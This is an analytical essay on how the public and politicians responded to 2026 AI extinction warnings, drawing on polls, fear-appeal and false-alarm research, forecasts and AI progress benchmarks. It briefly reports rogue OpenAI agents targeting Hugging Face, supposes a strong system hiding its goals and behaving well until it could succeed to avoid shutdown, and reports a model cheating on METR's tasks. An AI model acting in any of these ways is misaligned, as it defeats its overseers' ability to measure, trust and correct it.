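The Argument's poll came three months before the warnings, so we would need a comparable figure from afterwards to tell whether salience rose. The election is a rough substitute. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and industry groups did poorly, but a group can back candidates who would have won anyway.

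Voters did oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). These measures gave them a direct say over a visible building nearby, and no ballot offered a similar choice about extinction. Voters' willingness to act may therefore depend on whether they believe acting will make a difference, as well as on how much a danger frightens them.

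### Fearing AI and using it anyway

Americans also kept using AI while they worried about it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who used it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November. The share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Most people in the Yahoo poll from the same autumn thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85 percent of those who had tried a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful.

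SmarterArticles asks what purpose such a belief serves if the people who hold it don't change their behaviour. It contrasts the polls with a February 2026 protest in London that drew about 300 people, which organisers called the largest ever on AI safety.

However, using a chatbot is a poor test of whether someone's fear is sincere. One person who gives up AI loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on the chance of extinction. The warnings were also about future systems, so a person can, without contradiction, trust today's chatbot with an email and fear what a company will build in 2029. The protest is better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because marching is a way to influence policy. But it took place in Britain six months before the warnings, so it can't show how Americans responded to them.

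A fairer test would count easy political actions, such as calls to Congress, donations and signatures, before and after 8 September. Stated support would not be enough, since far more people told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition than actually signed one.

### Whether the warnings were a distraction

Some critics thought the warnings helped the companies that issued them. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction gives executives a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that already exist. She found the timing suspicious because people of different political views were starting to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms.

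The polls show little sign that concern about these harms disappeared. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in late September about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A majority also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

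These results fit the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found little sign of distraction. The votes on data centres two months later also suggest that opposition survived. But neither the polls nor the votes can show whether opposition would have been stronger without the warnings. Lennard's argument is also partly about what executives and officials choose to discuss, which public polls don't measure.

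In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues instead that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI know best, and seldom ask where their predictions come from. This is a good reason to examine an insider's forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Ball himself reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

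Insiders have some information that the public lacks. VandeHei and Allen note that companies work with new models weeks before release and see early results from future ones months ahead. That makes insiders' warnings worth hearing, but it also means outsiders can't check some of the evidence.

### Whether the warnings were a sales pitch

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an extinction warning can also work as an advertisement. He reasons that customers will assume a technology that could end civilisation can handle their email. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for powerful products. He also points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

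Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. His argument is hard to test because evidence of sincerity doesn't count against it. The investment after 2023 doesn't show whether he is right either, since investors also saw AI improve and attract hundreds of millions of users in those years.

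If the warnings were meant as a sales campaign, the short-term results look bad. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. VandeHei and Allen describe companies in "full panic", afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. But a few days of falling prices can't show how the warnings will affect a company over several years.

Most of the public didn't accept the marketing explanation. In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders issued such warnings to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans evidently believed the warning and distrusted the people who gave it, which is reasonable if they thought those people were knowingly building something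 dangerous.

### What the warnings changed

The warnings most clearly affected what politicians talked about. Several members of Congress responded within two days, and Representative Don Beyer said he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly. So many similar statements that week are unlikely to have been a coincidence. But Washington was already worried about an incident in which rogue OpenAI agents had targeted Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The same post might have attracted much less attention in a quieter month.

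Most of the proposals were older. Lieu was renewing his call for a kill switch. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and formally presented it on the 23rd. Ball asks why Coxon's post had such an impact when people had made the same claims for years, and suggests that it may have been the final straw after unease had been building for a long time. That would match the pattern found in research on budgets and laws, where pressure grows slowly and policy then changes in a burst.

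The warnings may have contributed to the accord through the companies rather than through voters. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had all called for a slower pace. They lead AI work at four of the six companies that later accepted the December deadlines. When rivals have publicly said they want to slow down, each can accept a safety commitment with less fear that the others will refuse. But the companies also had a political reason to sign a voluntary agreement in September, since it could make a stricter law seem less necessary. Trump kept dismissing the danger, so his signature is not evidence that the warnings persuaded him.

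The election result is even harder to attribute to the warnings. Democrats won by wide margins, but the election was about many issues, and much of the anger about AI concerned jobs, electricity bills and data centres. The result could still affect the response to the warnings, because the new Congress is more likely to pass strong AI laws. Transformer notes that these laws would still need Trump's signature.

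The measures that followed don't show whether officials feared a sudden disaster or a gradual one. A kill switch is mainly useful in an emergency. Outside auditors and internal safety teams could catch a slow build-up of failures as well as signs of an imminent crisis, if they have access to the systems and the power to act on what they find. As of 5 December 2026, the companies had promised to appoint both but still had almost four weeks left to do so.

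## Fear, false alarms and complacency

Concern about AI was high after the September warnings but could still give way to complacency. Frightened people may decide nothing can be done. Others may stop listening after predictions fail, or put off acting until something unmistakable happens. An account of slow change may also convince people they have plenty of time.

### Whether frightening messages make people give up

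In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a well-known explanation of fatalism. In this model, people who receive a warning judge how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything effective about it. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large and a remedy seems within reach, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If it seems large but they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message as ways of doing this.

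A remedy has to seem both effective and like something the audience can act on. Someone who hears that only a treaty between the United States and China can prevent an AI catastrophe may believe the treaty would work but see no way to help bring it about.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, to measure how far frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction the messages recommended.

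| Messages | Average effect (*d*) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
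| Very frightening compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

These results count against the idea that fear usually backfires. Messages without reassurance about the remedy still worked, though only about half as well. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no detectable benefit or harm, but this comparison drew on only 21 samples.

Most of the research was about health, and only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. This matters because leaving out the remedy is a bigger omission in a warning about AI than in one about smoking. A smoker knows how to avoid lung cancer without being told, but most readers don't already know a remedy for AI risk.

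Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) applied a stricter test in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did, and they found just six. Threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think the remedy would work (*d* = 0.31), so a frightening message without a credible remedy may achieve nothing. In the German tipping-point experiment, efficacy beliefs did not change, which gives no sign that sudden-change messages make people feel helpless.

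If the difference between one-time and repeated actions carries over to AI, fear may increase support for a single emergency measure more than for years of supervision. But Tannenbaum and colleagues compared different studies with different subjects, so something else could explain the difference.

### One gloomy message with several effects

A message can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach.

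The same message appeared to reduce tree planting. Participants could have up to eight real trees planted by doing a dull task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. None of the eleven approaches increased the number of trees. The ones that reduced it also took the longest to complete, so participants may have stopped because they ran out of time or patience, not because they lost hope. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

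The gloomy message also lowered support for climate policy among people who had low or moderate belief in climate change beforehand. Their reaction looks more like rejection of the message than fatalism, but the results don't show what they were thinking.

A campaigner who judged the message by how widely it spread would have wrongly called it the best of the eleven. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The number of views on Coxon's post does not measure whether its readers became more willing to support a policy or do anything else.

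### What false storm warnings do to trust

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered coastal residents to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter ran less than two weeks after Fran, which included 271 people in two South Carolina towns. Of these, 42 percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent evacuated for Fran, after the false alarm.

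Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase does not prove that the false alarm was harmless. But only a few of the people who said they would stay next time gave earlier false alarms as a reason. Most of the others either thought their homes were safe or had to work.

Dow concluded, however, that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Residents relied mainly on the media, especially the Weather Channel. A false alarm can therefore damage trust in the people who raise it without making the public less afraid of the danger.

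Researchers have more data on tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. They inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, but did not observe how people responded.

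For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers' model implies that if 60 percent of people in one county protected themselves, about 55 percent would do so in a similar county with a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher.

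Distrust does not easily explain this result, because people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred bore little relation to the actual rate. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official rate was above half in most areas. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, a county's actual rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had.

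Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate for tornado warnings and whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. The average county rate was about 87 percent, and 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. A county with two or three warnings can reach 100 percent by chance, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

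People's beliefs about accuracy may still affect trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The errors included failures to warn of tornadoes, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by withholding warnings.

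An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and followed the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the usual false-alarm rate made no significant difference. A very low rate led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped most, improving both compliance and decisions.

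Some people do stop responding to warnings after false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren repeatedly went off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. But Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond if they understand the basis for the warning. That basis is easier to understand when a hurricane turns north at the last moment than when a siren sounds for no reason.

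### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. Engineers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat "00" as 1900 and fail, a problem known as Y2K. Governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Few serious failures occurred, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

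That conclusion doesn't follow. If the repairs were certain to work, a quiet New Year was equally probable whether the original danger was large or small, so it is not evidence either way. The faults were real. In England, engineers missed one that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from a Down's syndrome test.

Places that made few repairs provide better evidence. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was probably unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, since repairing a power station's controls could be essential even if checking every office printer was a waste.

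Y2K engineers could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether it failed. AI safety researchers can test present models in controlled conditions, but they cannot test future systems. If outside auditors find a dangerous fault and a company repairs it, the public will see only that nothing happened. A published record of the fault, and of what the model did before the repair, would make the warning harder to dismiss later.

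### Dated forecasts about AI

A forecast with a date is useful because people can check it, but it can also look like a false alarm. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity a few years later.

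The title was more definite than the forecast, so a reader who remembers only the title would not know how uncertain the forecast was. The group regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo thought the odds would reach 50 percent only in 2028, and his co-authors gave later dates. The most likely year can come before the 50 percent date because a forecast can peak in one year and still spread most of its probability over the decades that follow.

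In December 2025 the group published a new model that pushed its forecast for the full automation of coding back by several years, to around the early 2030s. It did so mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 then sharply shortened its forecasts, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

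Good forecasters should revise their dates in both directions as evidence arrives. If they always moved them later, they could have predicted the next delay and included it from the start. Someone who follows only the headlines could still conclude from the revisions that the group keeps changing its mind and knows nothing. The revisions do show that the forecasts are very uncertain, and a large change within a year is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

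These forecasts have not failed yet, because 2027 has not begun. If 2027 ends without such a system, the November 2026 forecast will look worse than the April 2025 one, because it was more confident. But one missed forecast would still be only weak evidence that the danger is unreal.

There is little sign so far that the postponement made the public stop listening. The September 2026 warnings came only nine months later and got an enormous response. YouGov recorded a temporary fall in concern after the 2023 warnings. That could reflect lost trust, but the subject may just have dropped out of the news.

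Evidence about storm warnings is of limited use for AI forecasts. A tornado warning usually proves right or wrong within an hour, and residents may experience dozens. A forecast about AI can take years to resolve, and people can still disagree about whether the milestone was reached. Forecasters could make their forecasts easier to judge by defining the milestone in advance, giving a probability for each year and explaining every revision as prominently as the original forecast.

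### The disappointment over GPT-5

People who have learned to expect a leap can also treat an ordinary advance as a false alarm. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Sam Altman said talking to it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate. Many users were disappointed, partly because the system that chose which version of the model should answer was faulty on the first day, which made GPT-5 perform worse.

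Some observers took the disappointment as evidence that progress was levelling off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had assumed a rapid takeoff in which one model would leave all the others behind.

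AI improved enormously over the following year instead of reaching a plateau. The evidence for a plateau was weak even in August 2025. OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4 in March 2023, the latest only four months before GPT-5. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on that model but a large one on GPT-4. People had got used to the models in between, much as they get used to warmer winters.

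Sacks had a reasonable point about the story in which one company suddenly pulls far ahead. The fact that several companies have similar models is evidence against that story, at least for now. It is not evidence that AI is safe, because danger could also come from steady progress by many companies. A sudden-change narrative can therefore cause complacency when people treat it as the only way AI could be dangerous and then see no sudden change.

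These reactions came from a few prominent commentators, and the public may not have drawn the same conclusion.

### Waiting for an unmistakable event

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign before preparing for human-level AI will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two people who were working with the researchers and ignored it.

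Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly because it tells everyone at once that it is socially acceptable to leave. People who smell smoke already have some evidence of a fire, but they don't want to look foolish by panicking alone. He expected no equivalent for AI. He thought experts would disagree about every new result, and that each result would seem less impressive once people understood how it worked.

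Yudkowsky also argued that even the inventors of a technology can think it is far away. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two flew in 1903. Such cases show that experts can be surprised, but Yudkowsky chose them because they fit his argument. A fair test would also count inventions that experts thought were close but that never arrived.

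Katja Grace of AI Impacts disagreed in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She pointed out that people often act on a danger without any alarm, as their concern grows with the evidence. For example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer before most people had noticed any harm. Grace also doubted that fear of embarrassment is the main reason people fail to act.

Other researchers expect smaller accidents to serve as warnings. In Christiano's slow takeoff, some of the earlier, weaker systems should fail in visible but survivable ways. People could then learn from these failures, as aviation regulators learn from crashes.

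How much people could learn from early failures depends on whether later ones resemble them. A weak system with a goal its owners don't share may pursue it and fail, which gives them a warning. A stronger one might predict that a failed attempt would get it shut down, and behave well until it could succeed. If so, a long period without incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. Rogue OpenAI agents caused an incident that worried Washington before any catastrophe, as people who expect smaller warnings would predict. But it took a resignation letter to turn that worry into a national argument, and the president still called fears of extinction a hoax. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of disagreement to continue whatever the evidence.

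Governments and companies could decide in advance, without waiting for everyone to agree, that a developer must stop and add safeguards if its model passes a particular test of dangerous ability. If a model passed and officials didn't act, they would have to explain why they weren't following their own rule, which is harder than calling the result inconclusive.

### Whether gradual accounts reassure people

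The available experiments provide little evidence that a story of slow change makes people relax. In the German climate experiment, people who read the steady message were as worried as those who had read nothing. Menon and Zhang found that a forecast of transformative AI by 2060, if anything, raised concern about jobs. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people worried at least as much about slowly ceding control to AI as about superintelligence.

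All of these texts described something harmful. A gradual account that leaves out the harm could have a different effect. For example, Sacks responded to GPT-5 by presenting the lack of a rapid takeoff as good news. This is a single case, and he may have wanted to reach that conclusion anyway.

Gradual danger could also reassure people through arithmetic. Lim and colleagues describe a tendency to focus on the low probability of a disaster in the near future and neglect the much higher probability over a longer period. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is

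1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. Someone who looks only at next year's risk has a good reason to postpone preparing, and will have the same reason the year after. A communicator could give the thirty-year figure alongside the yearly one, but no study described here tests whether this would help with AI.

Slow dangers often also seem distant, and the distance may be what reassures people. Of the eleven approaches that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested, making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

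### Making a distant risk feel close

AI can now produce much more personal warnings. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. The program asks about their circumstances and writes an opening scene. As they continue the story, it suggests short additions, which they can accept or reject.

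The researchers tested it in two preregistered experiments. In one, with 1,007 people, those who used the program for its main task imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the program's advantage in standard deviations.

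| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but attitudes toward policy changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the policy questions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

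If it is right, such stories could still affect opinions on unfamiliar AI risks, but would have less effect once people had taken sides. The effects may also fade over time, which the researchers could not have seen because they measured them straight after the writing.

The method could also distort beliefs. A vivid story about the reader's own life is not evidence that the event is likely, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the program to make an invented risk feel real. Some participants in the satellite experiment doubted the stories. Of the 78 substantive complaints, 29 were about implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

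Other participants thought so much about their own difficulties that they overlooked the policy. Many of those who imagined the satellite attack realised how much they relied on card and phone payments. In the payments disaster, someone who realised the same thing might start keeping cash at home and never ask why the banks had closed their settlement offices.

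## Whether measured AI progress is smooth or sudden

People can get used to steady change or mistake it for a leap, so their impressions are a poor guide to how AI has progressed. Measurements are a better guide and can help show whether a new system breaks from the trend or continues a steep one.

### How often technologies break from their trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for breaks from trend in the history of technology. The researchers collected figures for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years early it came:

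years early = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

In their own example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800, so the jump is

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

Subtracting the five years matters because, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a break.

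The researchers found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends. Many of these were in patchy data, where the earlier trend was hard to identify. Only ten events caused clear jumps of a century or more, and 12 of the trends contained at least one such jump. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. These figures probably overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

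This history gives very different estimates for AI depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had about one clear century-sized jump per thousand years, which would make one in the next decade very unlikely. But AI sets records much more often than cathedral builders did, and about 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. At that rate, a run of 13 records, which AI can set in under two years, would have about a 17 percent chance of including at least one jump.

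AI's earlier history was fairly smooth. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the ratings of chess programs rose so steadily that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that made an important advance in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Whether something counts as a break also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships, the best available comparison, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

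Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which that rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a real jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### A single score for AI ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs scores on at least four of the more than three dozen benchmarks to be included, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

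The index clearly began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change to April 2024, before reasoning models came out, so they may not fully explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, since its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics.

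One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, up from a previous best of 130. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over a year, but it took under three months. By AI Impacts' method, the score came about ten months early.

That is far short of ten years, but the ten-year standard was designed for bridges and pyramids and doesn't suit a field that moves this fast. At the present rate, ten years of progress would be 140 points, about three times the best models' total gain since GPT-4 in March 2023. A jump in AI could fall short of that standard and still leave a government no time to react.

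The table compares some record-setting models with Epoch's straight-line trend since September 2024.

| Model | Date | Score | Trend at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
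| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | About 166 | About +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | About 168 | About +6 |

The models up to June 2026 lie close to the line partly because Epoch fitted it to them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later, so they are a better test. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describe its score as higher than expected from the earlier trend. The score was right at the top of Epoch's 90 percent prediction range for the next record, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 in mid-November.

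Part of the gap may come from changes in the index. Astra scored 166 when Lee first analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 169, and Fable 5.1 had gone from 164 to 166. But Fable 5.2 was not the only model above the line for October. Claude Opus 5.5, at 169, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 168, were slightly above it.

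The autumn models therefore seem to be a few months ahead of an already fast trend. They could be the start of a steeper one, but a handful of results within three months aren't enough to tell. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had the same difficulty with results from earlier in 2026. He warned that one striking data point might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies could not sustain.

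A model can also seem like a sudden advance when its score is close to the trend. *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Fable 5 a "step change", especially on long sessions with very hard problems. Fable 5 scored half a point above the trend on the index. Karpathy may still have been right about those problems, because an average over many tests can hide a large gain in one skill.

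Progress can also be uneven across skills. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. *AI Radar #31*, by Against Moloch, describes an Epoch analysis which found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding the flaws. A danger that depends on one fast-improving skill could arrive earlier than the index suggests.

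The index also lacks a fixed unit, such as the metre used for bridge lengths, so nobody can show that a rise from 130 to 140 is as large as a rise from 160 to 170. The straight line shows that test scores rose steadily under one statistical model, but the same results could form a curve on another scale.

### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly software work, that these systems can finish. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

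From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's review of a prediction that proved too low, explains that this trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Projecting the trend back from the end of the year gives roughly 7 hours for February, so the model was about half a year ahead.

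Epoch had estimated that horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024, so Opus 4.6 may have been on that faster trend. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain because METR's test had few very long tasks, and for many of those the researchers had to guess how long a person would take.

Since then the test has nearly run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. On the old trend, going from 11 to 270 hours would take more than two and a half years. METR considered none of the figures robust.

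The latest observation in Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, a chart based on METR's results, is from April 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it can measure models well after their release and may skip some. The series therefore has no reliable current value and can't show whether the autumn models broke from the trend.

### Falling costs

Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents this as the fastest fall in cost of any transformative technology in history.

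Individual cases vary widely around that average. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

A more recent case shows how a small gain in ability can look like a sudden drop in price. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score in November at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A steady 13-fold yearly fall would have reduced the cost only to around 60 or 70 percent of Astra's in the roughly two months between them. But Sol belongs to a cheaper line of models, and the previous Sol, at the same price per word processed, had scored only two points below Astra, so a two-point gain was enough to produce the apparent drop.

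These costs have certainly fallen fast, but a single yearly average can't show whether the fall sped up in 2026.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose an AI system has to complete 50 steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, its chance of finishing is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or 0.5 percent. At 99 percent reliability per step, the chance is 60 percent. A user who watches single steps sees a good system get somewhat better, while a user who needs the whole task done sees a useless system become useful.

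This can happen without any change in the pace of improvement. In the table, the system's error rate halves every six months.

| Months from the start | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 50 | 8% |
| 12 | 25 | 28% |
| 18 | 12.5 | 53% |
| 24 | 6.25 | 73% |

Someone who tried the system at the start, gave up and came back 18 months later would probably think there had been a breakthrough. Exponential growth bias would add to their surprise.

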